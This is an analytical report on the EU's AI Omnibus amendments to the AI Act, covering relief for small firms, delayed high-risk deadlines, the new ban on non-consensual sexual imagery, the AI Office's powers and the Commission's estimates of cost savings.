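A hypothetical company that sells CV-sorting software starts with eight employees and no partner or linked enterprises. As a microenterprise, it could use the simplified documentation and the simplified quality management system even under the original Act. The table shows its position at three later sizes.

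| | SME: 60 employees, €12 million turnover | Small mid-cap: 400 employees, €120 million | Large: 2,500 employees, €600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified documentation form | Yes | Yes (new) | No |
| Simplified quality management | Yes (new) | No | No |
| Priority in national sandboxes | Yes | No | No |
| Priority in an EU-level sandbox, for systems it covers | Yes (new) | Yes (new) | No |
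| Lower assessment fees, where an assessor is needed | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum fine, high-risk breach | €360,000 | €3.6 million (was €15 million) | €18 million |
| Maximum fine, misleading information | €120,000 | €1.2 million (was €7.5 million) | €7.5 million |
| Maximum fine, banned practice | €840,000 | €35 million | €42 million |

Under the original rules, the company would have needed a full quality management system once it had ten employees. It can now wait until it stops being an SME, when it should be able to afford a compliance officer. This is probably the most useful change for a young company, because a team of 12 can hardly spare anyone to write procedures.

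When the company becomes a small mid-cap, it keeps the documentation form, but its quality management system must cover all 13 aspects in full. It also loses its priority in national sandboxes. Its maximum fine for a high-risk breach now rises with its turnover. Previously, it would have jumped to €15 million.

If the company later reaches 800 employees and a turnover of €160 million, and stays there for two years, it becomes a large company. Its maximum fine for a high-risk breach then rises from €4.8 million to €15 million, and it must write its technical documentation in full.

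A company that develops software for ranking job applicants must meet the same requirements for the software itself, whatever the company's size. It has to train and test the software on suitable data, tell employers how accurate the software is and make sure a recruiter can override the ranking. Applicants should therefore get the same protection whether the developer is small or large, at least on paper.

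### How much the reliefs are worth

The lighter obligations do very little for a typical small business. A recruitment agency with 40 employees that buys CV-sorting software is a deployer. The Act does not require it to write technical documentation or have a quality management system, so simplifying those requirements does not help it. Its maximum fine was already the lower of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. Clearer guidance can help the agency, but its small size does not reduce its duties as a user of the software.

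Small providers gain more, though how much is uncertain. ACT cites Commission estimates that compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros, and notes that postponing the deadline does not change that cost. If the figure is right, even a modest percentage saving would matter to a company earning €2 million a year. However, ACT does not say how much of the cost comes from paperwork that the form and guidelines could shorten and how much from testing and data.

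The value also depends on when the Commission finishes its work. Lawmakers gave it until 1 August 2027 to publish guidelines on overlaps with product-safety laws, and until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for monitoring AI systems after sale. They set no date for the documentation form or the guidelines on simplified quality management. Shortly after the AI Omnibus entered into force in late July 2026, ACT was still complaining about a lack of templates and practical tools. Businesses say they need at least a year to comply with a single standard, so a company with a December 2027 deadline should be starting now. If the form arrives in autumn 2027, the most careful small firms will already have paid to prepare the full documentation.

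The trade group ACT broadly supports the changes but has reservations. It had campaigned to include small mid-caps and counts that as a success, because many of its members hope to outgrow the SME limits long before they can afford a large compliance department. It still sees gaps, including the shortage of assessors. This is a serious problem for a small maker of medical devices, since a shorter form will not speed up approval if no assessor is free to read it. ACT also wanted a clearer answer on how the AI Act fits with the GDPR and the EU's rules for online platforms, and got only a partial one.

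Its complaint that lawmakers gave no relief on general-purpose models is weaker. The duties for those models fall on the developer, and most small firms build on a model someone else trained. The complaint is fair for the few that train their own, especially given the size of the fines they face.

In the wider debate on simplification, some microenterprises have asked lawmakers to set objectives and trust business owners to decide how to meet them, EUbusiness reports. The AI Omnibus mostly takes the opposite approach, with an official form and official guidelines on what a company may simplify. A firm with no lawyer may well prefer a form to an open-ended objective, because it can tell when a form is complete.

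## What else did the deal loosen, and what did it tighten?

Most of the AI Omnibus applies to companies of every size. Parliament and the Council postponed the high-risk rules and excluded some product features from them, but hardly changed the technical requirements for high-risk systems. They also lightened several smaller duties. At the same time, they banned AI tools that make sexual images of people without their consent and gave the Commission's AI Office stronger powers over the largest AI companies.

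The table compares the two versions of the Act, based on the European Union's final text and Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy.

| Subject | Old rule | New rule | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses (Annex III) | Rules start on 2 August 2026 | Rules start 16 months later | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk products (Annex I) | Rules start on 2 August 2027 | Rules start 12 months later | 2 August 2028 |
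| High-risk systems already on sale | Exempt if on sale before 2 August 2026 and not significantly redesigned | Exempt if on sale before the new start dates and not significantly redesigned | Cut-offs: 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| Safety components | Parts with a safety function, or whose failure is dangerous | Same, but with "safety function" defined and convenience features excluded | With the Annex I rules |
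| Machinery | AI Act and Machinery Regulation both apply | Machinery Regulation applies, with AI requirements added | By 2 August 2028 |
| Duties that duplicate product law | Both laws apply, with combined paperwork | Commission limits the AI Act's duties where protection is equivalent | Commission must act by 2 August 2027 |
| AI literacy | Take measures to ensure a sufficient level | Take measures to support it | 27 July 2026 |
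| Registering systems judged not high-risk | Entry includes the reasons and the countries of sale | Entry leaves both out | With the Annex III rules |
| Sensitive data for bias checks | Only providers of high-risk systems may use it | Other providers and deployers may too, with the same safeguards | 27 July 2026 |
| Sexual images without consent, child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on AI systems that make them | 2 December 2026 |
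| Marking AI-generated content | All systems from 2 August 2026 | Four extra months for systems already on sale | 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office | Supervises systems that a company builds on its own model | Sole supervisor of these and of AI in very large platforms, with detailed powers | 2 August 2026 |

### New dates and a lasting exemption

The delay covers users of high-risk systems as well as developers. An employer that ranks job applicants with AI, for instance, will not have to follow the Act's rules for deployers of high-risk systems until December 2027.

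High-risk systems that are on the market before the rules start will never have to comply unless their design later changes significantly. The original Act already included this exemption, with a cut-off of 2 August 2026. Lawmakers moved the cut-off to the new start dates, so products launched during the delay can qualify too.

They also explained in recital 39 that the exemption covers a whole type and model, not only the units a company has already sold. For example, a developer that sells the first copy of a CV-sorting program in November 2027 can sell the same program to 500 more employers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules. A competitor that launches a near-identical program in January 2028 has to meet all of them. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and avoid major redesigns afterwards.

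How long the exemption lasts will depend on what counts as a significant change, which lawmakers did not define. The Act does define a "substantial modification", roughly a change that the system's initial assessment under the Act did not foresee, but an exempt system has never had that assessment. A lift's control system may stay the same for a decade, but hiring software changes much more often. Its developer could argue that retraining the model on newer CVs does not change its design, though a regulator might disagree.

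Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities get less leeway. They must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the system's design has not changed.

### Which product features are high-risk

An AI feature in a regulated product can be high-risk if it is a safety component. The original definition covered any part that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Lawmakers kept both tests but defined a safety function as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. They also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, efficiency, convenience, quality control and similar purposes.

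For example, a lift might use AI to predict which floors will be busy. If the prediction is wrong, people wait longer, so the AI is not a safety component. An AI sensor that detects a hand between closing doors is a safety component. AI that controls the lift's speed would also count if its failure could injure someone, even if the manufacturer describes it as an energy saver, because lawmakers added that such systems qualify despite the new exclusions. The change gives manufacturers more certainty about harmless features, but it narrows the definition less than the exclusions alone would.

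Another change helps makers of connected devices. If a product needs an outside assessment only because it might interfere with radio signals, that assessment no longer makes the AI inside it high-risk.

Lawmakers also confirmed that a manufacturer does not have to use an outside assessor just because its product includes high-risk AI. If the product's own law allows self-assessment based on harmonised standards, the manufacturer can still choose it, but only if it also follows standards, or equivalent Commission specifications, that cover all the AI Act's requirements for the system. This option is of little use until those standards or specifications exist.

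Lawmakers wanted more assessors, so they let bodies that already check products under other laws, such as the medical device rules, also assess AI requirements under certain conditions. These bodies must apply for approval under the AI Act by late January 2028, six months before the Act's product rules start. Where the product law allows it, they can apply for approval under both laws at once.

### A factory robot under the old and new law

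We can return to the example of a factory robot with an AI camera that stops its arm when a worker comes close, and assume that machine-safety law requires an outside assessment.

Under the original Act, the camera system would have been high-risk from 2 August 2027. The manufacturer would have had to test it, document it, check its training data and provide for human oversight. It would also have needed a quality management system, a plan for monitoring the camera after sale and a process for reporting serious incidents. These duties would have added to those in the Machinery Regulation, and the manufacturer could have been fined under the AI Act for breaching them.

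Under the new law, the camera instead has to meet the AI requirements that the Commission must add to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. These must cover the same subjects. The manufacturer will probably still have to show that the camera recognises a kneeling worker, but will do so under one law. Until standards for AI in machinery exist, the manufacturer can rely on the AI Act's standards. The AI Act's fines no longer apply to these duties, so the penalties will depend on machine-safety law.

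The manufacturer gains a year and a simpler set of rules, but does not yet know what those rules will be. Parliament or the Council can block the Commission's text within two months, or four if either asks for more time. Lawmakers have provided no fallback if the Commission is late. In that case, the AI Act's requirements would not apply to the camera and the Machinery Regulation would not yet contain their replacements, so only the general machine-safety rules would protect the worker.

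The move does not cover every use of AI in the same factory. If the robot's camera also rated how quickly each employee worked, that use would fall under Annex III, which covers monitoring people at work, and the AI Act's high-risk rules would apply to it in full from December 2027. A system that only inspected finished parts for scratches would probably not be high-risk unless a missed scratch could be dangerous, because quality control is on the list of exclusions.

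Lawmakers also made it easier to test AI products outside the laboratory. The original Act allowed companies to test only Annex III systems in real-world conditions outside a sandbox. Makers of medical devices, toys and lifts can now do so too. For machinery, cars and other products in Section B of Annex I, each member state decides whether to allow such tests and must first set rules for them. The robot's manufacturer might therefore be able to run a trial in one country but not in another. Governments now have until August 2027, instead of August 2026, to open their national sandboxes.

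### Overlapping rules for other products

Medical devices, toys and lifts remain subject to both the AI Act and their own sectoral laws. The new Article 2(13) gives the Commission until 2 August 2027 to specify which duplicated AI Act duties it will limit for these products. The overall level of protection must not fall.

For example, the medical device rules already require companies that make software to look for tumours in scans to manage risks to patients. The Commission might decide that this duty is equivalent to the AI Act's duty to manage risk and apply only one of them. The AI Act's rules on checking training data for bias would still apply if the Commission found no equivalent to them. Much will depend on how closely the Commission compares the two laws, because duties with the same name can cover different risks.

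Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to the Commission's decision, and either can extend this to six. If the Commission acts on the last permitted day, manufacturers may not have a final answer until February 2028, six months before the rules start. Many will have to prepare for both laws in the meantime.

The Commission must also request technical standards that cover both laws. Lawmakers asked for this "without undue delay" but set no date. The first AI Act standard appeared 18 months after its original deadline, so manufacturers would be unwise to count on joint standards by August 2028.

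One apparent simplification changes nothing because it repeats a rule already in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for connected products. Under certain conditions, a product that meets that act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. According to recital 19, lawmakers repeated the rule to make it more visible.

### Staff training, the public register and bias checks

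The original AI Act required companies to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff who work with AI. Companies now have to support the development of that literacy, and lawmakers added that companies need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. A recruitment agency must still take steps such as training its recruiters to recognise when a ranking is unreliable, but it does not break the law if one recruiter learns little from a reasonable course. The change is modest because the old duty, qualified by "to their best extent", did not require a guarantee either.

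The deal's "simplified" registration gives the public less information. Providers that judge an Annex III system not to be high-risk must still register it and state which legal exception they rely on, but they no longer have to publish a summary of why they think it applies or list the countries where they sell the system. They must document their reasoning and give it to national authorities on request, so regulators can check it, but journalists and rejected applicants mostly cannot.

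The Omnibus gives companies wider permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, health or religion, to look for bias. A company that does not know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority will find it hard to tell whether its hiring tool ranks them lower. The original Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use such data for this purpose. The new Article 4a extends the permission to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models.

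A company may use the data only if strictly necessary, and only after concluding that other data, such as artificial or anonymous records, would not work. It must also restrict access, keep the data secure, record its reasons and delete the data once it has corrected the bias. For companies newly given this permission, the bias must be likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

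The permission may be less useful because one safeguard bars the company from passing the data on to other parties or letting them see it. A recruitment agency that finds a problem could tell the software's developer about the pattern, but could not send the developer the applicants' ethnic data to investigate.

Article 4a also took effect earlier than the old version would have, because lawmakers moved the permission out of the postponed high-risk chapter. Developers can already use it to prepare for December 2027. This is one of the few changes that could both reduce a burden and improve protection, though companies outside the high-risk rules have no duty to run such checks.

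### The ban on sexual images made without consent

The new ban covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, cites research showing that up to 95% of online deepfakes are non-consensual pornographic images and that 99% of deepfake pornography targets women.

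An app that someone sells as a way to undress people in photos is illegal because that is its purpose. The harder cases are general image generators, which can produce holiday scenes as well as abuse. Their providers break the law if all of these conditions are met:

- the prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable result of how the system works
- users can produce it repeatedly without significant technical changes
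- the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Safeguards can include removing sexual material from the training data, training the model to refuse requests, filtering its output and acting on reports of abuse. They do not have to be perfect, and a provider has not necessarily broken the ban if someone defeats good filters by extensively modifying a downloaded model. But if ordinary users find a wording that gets past the filters, the provider has to respond once it learns of the problem. Under recital 12, adequate measures should match the state of the art, so providers will have to do more as filtering improves.

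The ban on intimate images does not cover cartoons or pictures that reveal no intimate parts. It also allows brightening an existing nude photo, because that does not expose more of the body. A service may create nude images of people who consent, but it needs a reliable way to obtain and demonstrate that consent. For child sexual abuse material, consent is irrelevant. The exceptions are for activities that national law permits, such as police investigations and testing a system's safeguards.

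A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making prohibited material. The Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so whether the ban covers a teenager who uses AI to undress a classmate in a photo may depend on how authorities interpret that exemption. National criminal law may also cover the act, and the AI Act does not prevent prosecution.

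The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. Providers of general image generators must therefore again follow a rule before the official explanation is final, though makers of undressing apps have little need for one.

On the first afternoon of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing sites were still online in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation did the count for Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites had more than 38 million visits worldwide in October. A first-day count cannot show how well authorities will enforce the ban, but it shows that most of these sites did not withdraw from the EU voluntarily.

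### Marking AI-generated content

Providers of generative AI must mark its output in a format that software can read, so that others can detect it as artificial. For example, an image generator might embed an invisible signal in the pixels. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, but not ordinary editing help that leaves the content substantially the same. Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that providers' methods must be effective and reliable only as far as is technically feasible.

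The duty for AI generators to mark their output started on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. The extra time did not apply to the Act's other transparency duties.

Companies began preparing before the grace period ended. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August how it would mark text written by its Claude models. Some critics claimed that such marks make AI writing worse, but experts rejected this.

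### The AI Office's new powers

National authorities supervise most AI systems. The original Act let the AI Office supervise systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Omnibus makes the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems and adds to its remit systems built within one corporate group, as well as AI in very large online platforms and search engines.

If an American developer builds a hiring assistant on its own language model and sells it across Europe, the AI Office would supervise the developer, while national authorities would supervise the employers that use the assistant. The AI Office would also supervise a chatbot built into a platform such as X. Exceptions apply to areas that need specialist supervision, including regulated products, critical infrastructure, policing, the courts and some financial services.

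The AI Office can demand documents, order a company to explain how its system works and inspect business premises. During an inspection, its officials can copy records, question staff and seal rooms, with a judge's permission where national law requires it. The office can also accept a company's promises to change and make them binding. If a company is breaking the Act, the office can fine it and order it to comply.

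The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaching any provision that applies to them. National authorities work from a narrower list of offences that carry fines at that level, which omits some of the Act's duties, including AI literacy.

It can also impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate, up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the calculation is:

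average daily turnover = €36.5 billion ÷ 365 = €100 million

maximum daily penalty = 5% × €100 million = €5 million

The company can challenge such penalties at the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase them.

These changes tighten enforcement, but they also simplify it for large technology companies, which will deal with one supervisor instead of up to 27. Having a single supervisor is closer to the uniform enforcement Draghi called for than most of the AI Omnibus. It depends on the AI Office having enough staff. Lawmakers required the Commission to give the office adequate resources but did not specify a budget or staffing level.

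National authorities keep some influence. If one has good reason to suspect a company the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months. Evidence is harder to share between cases under different laws. Officials who enforce the EU's rules for online platforms may use information from an AI Act case only if the company agrees, and officials who enforce the AI Act need the same consent to use information from a platform case.

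A less noticed change affects companies that build on other firms' AI. If a company turns a general text-analysis tool into a hiring tool, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and needs information from the original developer. Lawmakers specified that the developer must provide documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing, where relevant. Developers that fail to cooperate now face the same fines as for other high-risk breaches. But a developer can avoid the duty by clearly stating that customers must not turn its tool into a high-risk system, and many will probably say so in their contracts.

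### What lawmakers left alone

The Act still sorts AI systems by risk, the list of sensitive uses in Annex III is the same, and the eight earlier bans remain. Within days of the Omnibus taking effect, the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat it as a general pause.

The duties for general-purpose models did not change either. Developers must still document their models, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content used for training. Some models pose "systemic risk", meaning their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must also test for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

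Draghi criticised the extra duties for the most powerful models in 2024, but the simplification left them intact. Lawmakers made only a procedural change in this area, to the official code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. The Commission can no longer approve such a code through a formal legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate.

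## Will the changes make European firms more competitive?

The AI Omnibus will probably spare a few thousand companies a costly and confusing start to the high-risk rules, but its effect on the economy as a whole looks too small to notice. The Commission's highest estimate of the savings is about €25 for every €1 million of EU output, and more than half of those savings depend on a change that lawmakers adopted only in part.

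### What the Commission counted

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied both digital bills, estimates that the AI Omnibus would save companies between €293 million and €429 million a year, and public authorities another €3.7 million.

The better-known figure of €5 billion by 2029 covers the whole Digital Omnibus package. European Commission staff reached it by adding three years of savings for companies, at up to €1.34 billion a year, and about €1 billion in one-off savings. Fewer cookie banners account for €820 million of the yearly savings, and lighter rules for cloud contracts account for nearly all of the one-off savings. Most of the €5 billion therefore depends on the data omnibus, which has yet to become law, although staff assumed it would apply from early 2027. The Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025)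 also gives a figure of €150 billion a year, but this is for electronic business wallets, a separate proposal.

For companies, the AI estimate has four parts.

| Proposed change | How staff reached the sum | Saving a year | In the final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies lose their AI literacy duty | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | Up to €222.75 million | Companies keep a softer duty |
| High-risk rules wait for standards | 34% of €200–600 million in yearly costs | €68–204 million | Later start, on fixed dates |
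| Small mid-caps get simpler documentation | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| Providers need not register systems they judge not to be high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 | They must register, with less information |

Commission staff conceded that there were "no reliable calculations for compliance costs", because most of the Act did not apply yet. They repeated a 2021 estimate that a high-risk system costs its provider at most about €10,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification. The trade group ACT attributes a much higher figure to the Commission, hundreds of thousands of euros per product, so any estimate of the total cost is a rough guess.

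For the two largest items, staff relied on a September 2025 Commission survey of companies in the AI Pact, all of which had volunteered to follow parts of the Act early. It received 44 replies, almost half from companies with more than 750 employees. On the literacy duty, 36% put their extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at between €10,000 and €50,000. Staff reasonably assumed that a typical firm would spend much less, but their figure of €1,000 is a judgement, and the survey is about as consistent with €300 or €3,000.

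The 34% is the increase in compliance costs that companies expected if they had to manage without standards. Of those who answered the question, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80%, 13% expected a rise of 50–80%, and 27% expected 20–50%. The other 40% gave no figure. Taking 80% for the top group and the middle of the other ranges, the sum is:

(20% × 80) + (13.3% × 65) + (26.7% × 35) + (40% × 0) = 34

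The average is 34% only if one counts the companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase. Among the companies that gave one, the average is about 57%, so staff may have set this item too low. The percentages also imply that no more than 30 companies answered.

The saving from waiting for standards is temporary, though, because companies would eventually have had the standards even without the delay. The €5 billion total still includes up to €204 million for this saving in each of the three years to 2029. But staff left out the ordinary compliance costs that companies avoid while the rules are on hold. By their figures, these could reach €600 million a year, although a company that pays in 2028 instead of 2026 has mostly postponed the expense.

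The calculation for small mid-caps seems to contain a mistake. Staff started with 38,000 companies and assumed that 41% use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that a tenth of the developers fall under the high-risk rules. That gives about 520 companies, not the published 1,250. Skipping the 41% step gives almost exactly the published number. Little money is at stake, but the error suggests that nobody checked the estimate very closely.

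Some press coverage and legal commentary overstated the relief for smaller firms. Eunews (2025) credited the extension of SME relief with savings of at least €225 million a year, but that figure is roughly the €2.5 million in savings for small mid-caps plus all the savings from the AI literacy change. Morrison Foerster welcomed the planned end of registration as relief for "a vast number of businesses", while Commission staff expected it to help at most 1,485 companies and save each two and a half hours of work.

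Without the literacy and registration items, the total savings fall to between €70 million and €207 million a year, plus whatever companies save from the softer versions of those duties. Even the original maximum of €429 million is only about 0.05% of the €791 billion in value that the EU's information and communication technology sector added in 2022. It is also small compared with the roughly $60 billion gap in AI venture capital between the EU and the US in 2023.

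*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), published by the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, objects that Commission staff counted savings but no costs. For instance, they left out what taxpayers would have paid for the training meant to replace the AI literacy duty. The Centre points out that the Commission's own guidance is for officials to check whether a cost saving reduces a rule's benefits.

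### The value of more time

The estimate probably leaves out the law's main benefit. Without the delay, companies would have faced the high-risk rules before the standards, authorities and assessors were ready. A manufacturer that loses six months of sales while it waits for an assessor may lose far more than it spends on paperwork. Commission staff mentioned this risk but did not quantify it.

The benefit also goes to relatively few companies. The staff assume that about 7,400 companies provide high-risk systems. If these companies share the €68–204 million equally, each saves roughly €9,000 to €27,000 a year while standards are missing, which would be noticeable for a firm with fifteen employees.

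AI developers asked for this kind of help. In the Commission's public consultation in spring 2025, 62 companies that develop AI, or 77.5% of those that answered the question, named the lack of standards, guidance and similar tools as the main obstacle to applying the Act. The complaint was accurate, although companies chose whether to respond and those that wanted a delay had a good reason to take part.

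The delay had costs too. For the eight months between the bill's proposal and publication, companies did not know which deadline they faced. In *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), the law firm William Fry recommended that companies keep working on high-risk compliance because it was not clear that the bill would pass. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, also told businesses to plan for August 2026. Companies that followed this advice spent money in early 2026 that less careful competitors could save. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, they may now face further costs to adapt.

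Companies that prepared early will still need most of that work by December 2027, and a bank or hospital may prefer a supplier that can already show its test results. But a competitor that prepared nothing can sell an untested system until the new deadline, and keep selling it afterwards if the design stays much the same. Consumer groups and some standards bodies had warned the Commission that delaying the rules would discourage companies from investing in compliance. Because the EU has already moved the deadline once, companies may now bet on a second delay, especially if the remaining standards are late again.

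### Certainty and duplicate checks

Fixed dates help companies plan, but companies also need to know what the law requires. Bruegel's *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) argued that the Commission's proposal would increase uncertainty for investors. The original Act already called for about two dozen guidelines and implementing acts, and the Commission promised more. Bruegel expected them to take years, and worried that industry working parties, which do not always represent the whole industry, would write what become legal standards in practice. AI is changing so fast that some guidelines could be out of date by the time the Commission approves them.

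Bruegel assessed the November 2025 proposal, before the fixed dates removed one source of uncertainty. Bruegel's criticism of guidelines still applies, but companies want them. In the AI Pact survey, 75% of respondents named unclear requirements and a lack of guidance as a challenge, and 72% thought a single platform for guidance and tools would help most. Their main problem is that the guidance is late, and the AI Omnibus does little to speed it up.

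Bruegel favours letting companies experiment in a much broader EU sandbox, arguing that the market punishes firms that sell bad AI before regulators can. This is plausible for a chatbot whose users can see its mistakes and leave. It is less convincing for CV-sorting software, because the employer is the customer and a rejected applicant cannot switch to another product.

The GDPR provides the clearest case of EU rules delaying AI. Bruegel says that several advanced models were held back in the EU for nearly a year because national authorities disagreed about training data. It attributes the delay to fragmented authority rather than compliance costs. The data omnibus might help, but the AI Omnibus does not address the problem. Bruegel also found new inconsistencies in the data omnibus, such as a plan to exempt media websites from automatic cookie refusals, which would distort the advertising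 market.

Duplicate checks are a more promising target. In its *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* (2025), written on behalf of AI start-ups and small firms, the European AI Forum complains of duplicate documentation and assessments, and of enforcement that differs between countries. The maker of a surgical robot would save time and money if it could prove the same thing just once, to one assessor. The final law moves towards this by exempting machinery and creating a power to switch off duplicate duties for other products.

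Commission staff did not estimate these savings, because neither measure was in the original proposal. The two measures could be the most valuable part of the law for manufacturers, but the Commission still has to write the rules. If it decides that few duties are equivalent, a medical device maker will gain little beyond an extra year to comply.

KIBV (2026), a German AI association, warned that larger companies can use contracts to push compliance work onto smaller AI suppliers that lack the capacity and control to do it, and asked lawmakers to forbid this. Even if a start-up has less paperwork to file with its regulator, it may still have to complete a long questionnaire for its biggest customer.

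### European firms and their rivals

A law makes European firms more competitive only if it helps them more than it helps their rivals. An American company that sells hiring software in Germany gets the same postponement as a German one. European firms may still gain more, because they usually sell a larger share of their products in the EU, and fixed compliance costs weigh more on small companies.

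The Jacques Delors Centre fears that looser or vaguer rules may strengthen foreign technology giants in markets they already dominate, because they have the lawyers to exploit any ambiguity. This objection is stronger against the data omnibus, which could free up more personal data for AI, than against a delay of the high-risk rules. Within the AI Omnibus, it applies best to the switch to a single supervisor, the AI Office. Commission staff expected the office to oversee at least 230 AI systems built on general-purpose models and up to 100 more inside large platforms, many of them from American companies.

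In their competitiveness check, European Commission staff gave the package their highest mark for cost and capacity to innovate, and a lower positive mark for international competitiveness. They based the international mark on better protection of trade secrets, which is part of the data omnibus. They covered the AI changes under costs, innovation and SMEs, and did not estimate the effect of those changes on investment, exports or productivity.

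### What lawyers and businesses made of it

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says the EU mainly bought itself time. Raposo believes the Act regulates too much and asks too much of high-risk systems. On this view, the delay solves nothing, because companies will face nearly the same requirements in December 2027. "Cosmetic" describes the changes for hiring or exam software well, but it fits factory machinery less well, since machinery makers now have one law to follow instead of two.

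The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and other groups, gave its opinion on the package in March 2026. Its rapporteur, Heiko Willems of the employers' group, wrote that the package "does not deliver the relief and clarity that companies hoped for" and was only a first step. Willems wanted lighter rules for industrial AI and for tools that companies sell to each other, and suggested exempting some AI that a corporate group uses only internally. In its reply, the Commission presented the opinion as support for its core objectives. The committee did back those aims, but it also asked for the changes to go further.

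For *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026), Politico spoke to 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the whole simplification drive. Firms said it was too slow, too costly and too complicated. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to create rules, and Martynas Barysas of the employers' federation BusinessEurope complained of "inertia" in working-level talks. Seventeen interviews are too few to represent European business, and most of the omnibus packages have nothing to do with AI. The Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025), a German foundation, had already found similar weaknesses in the programme, including blurred objectives and rushed design.

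Some groups are more positive. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, from the smart transport association ERTICO, describes the result as "more proportionate and innovation-friendly" but offers no measurements.

Disappointment among businesses is weak evidence that the law fails to help them. A trade body that says it is satisfied gives up its argument for the next round of cuts, which the Commission has already announced. Criticism from Bruegel and the Jacques Delors Centre is more useful, because they want opposite things from regulation but both doubt that the package makes the rules clearer.

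### What firms say holds them back

Surveys from 2025 suggest that a shortage of skills is a bigger reason than regulation that European firms do not use AI. A modest reform may therefore have less effect than it would if regulation were the main reason.

In Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026), which covers companies with at least ten employees, the most common reason for not using AI was a lack of expertise, followed by uncertainty about the legal consequences and concerns about data protection. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues found much the same order in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area*, using a survey by the European Central Bank and the Commission.

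| Survey | Who ran it | Who answered | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurostat, 2025 | EU and national statistics offices | Firms with 10 or more employees that had considered AI but did not use it | Expertise 70%, legal uncertainty 54%, data protection 53% |
| Ferrando and colleagues, December 2025 | ECB and Commission | About 6,000 firms in 12 euro area countries | AI skills; then data, privacy and ethics; then incompatible systems |
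| AI Pact, September 2025 | Commission | 44 companies | Unclear requirements and little guidance 75%, late standards 53% |
| SME panel, September–October 2025 | Commission | 106 SMEs | Unsure which rules apply 30%, access to standards and guidance 18%, unsure which authority is responsible 13% |

Public institutions ran and funded all of these surveys. The AI Pact and SME panel surveys asked about difficulties with the AI Act, so regulation was bound to come first. The Commission was preparing a simplification bill at the time. Only the Eurostat and ECB surveys show how legal worries rank against other obstacles. Even in the SME panel, just 8% complained of bureaucratic hurdles or duplicated procedures, far fewer than were unsure which rules applied to them. Commission staff noted that most SMEs in the panel did not know the digital laws well.

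Eurostat's percentages cover only firms that had considered AI and not adopted it. These were just 11.1% of all firms, according to *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry. The 54% of them that cited legal uncertainty therefore amount to about 6% of all firms. Euronews, drawing on another analysis of Eurostat data, puts the share at 7.5%. Most firms without AI had never considered it, and the survey does not show why.

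Legal worries are still common among the firms that did consider AI. The share citing data protection rose from 49% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, while the share that thought AI would not be useful fell from 21% to 18%. But many of these worries concern laws that the AI Omnibus does not change. For example, a small accountancy firm that avoids chatbots because it fears leaking clients' files is worried about the GDPR. Worries about "legal consequences" could also be about copyright or liability for a wrong answer. The AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply to most of these firms.

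European firms have also taken up AI quickly under the existing rules. According to Eurostat, the share using it rose from 8.1% in 2023 to 20% in 2025, although a broader definition explains part of the 2025 increase. Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* reports a share of 37% in Germany in 2026, and 73% among firms there with at least 250 employees. Adoption might have been even faster without the AI Act, but this growth makes it hard to argue that the Act keeps most firms from using AI.

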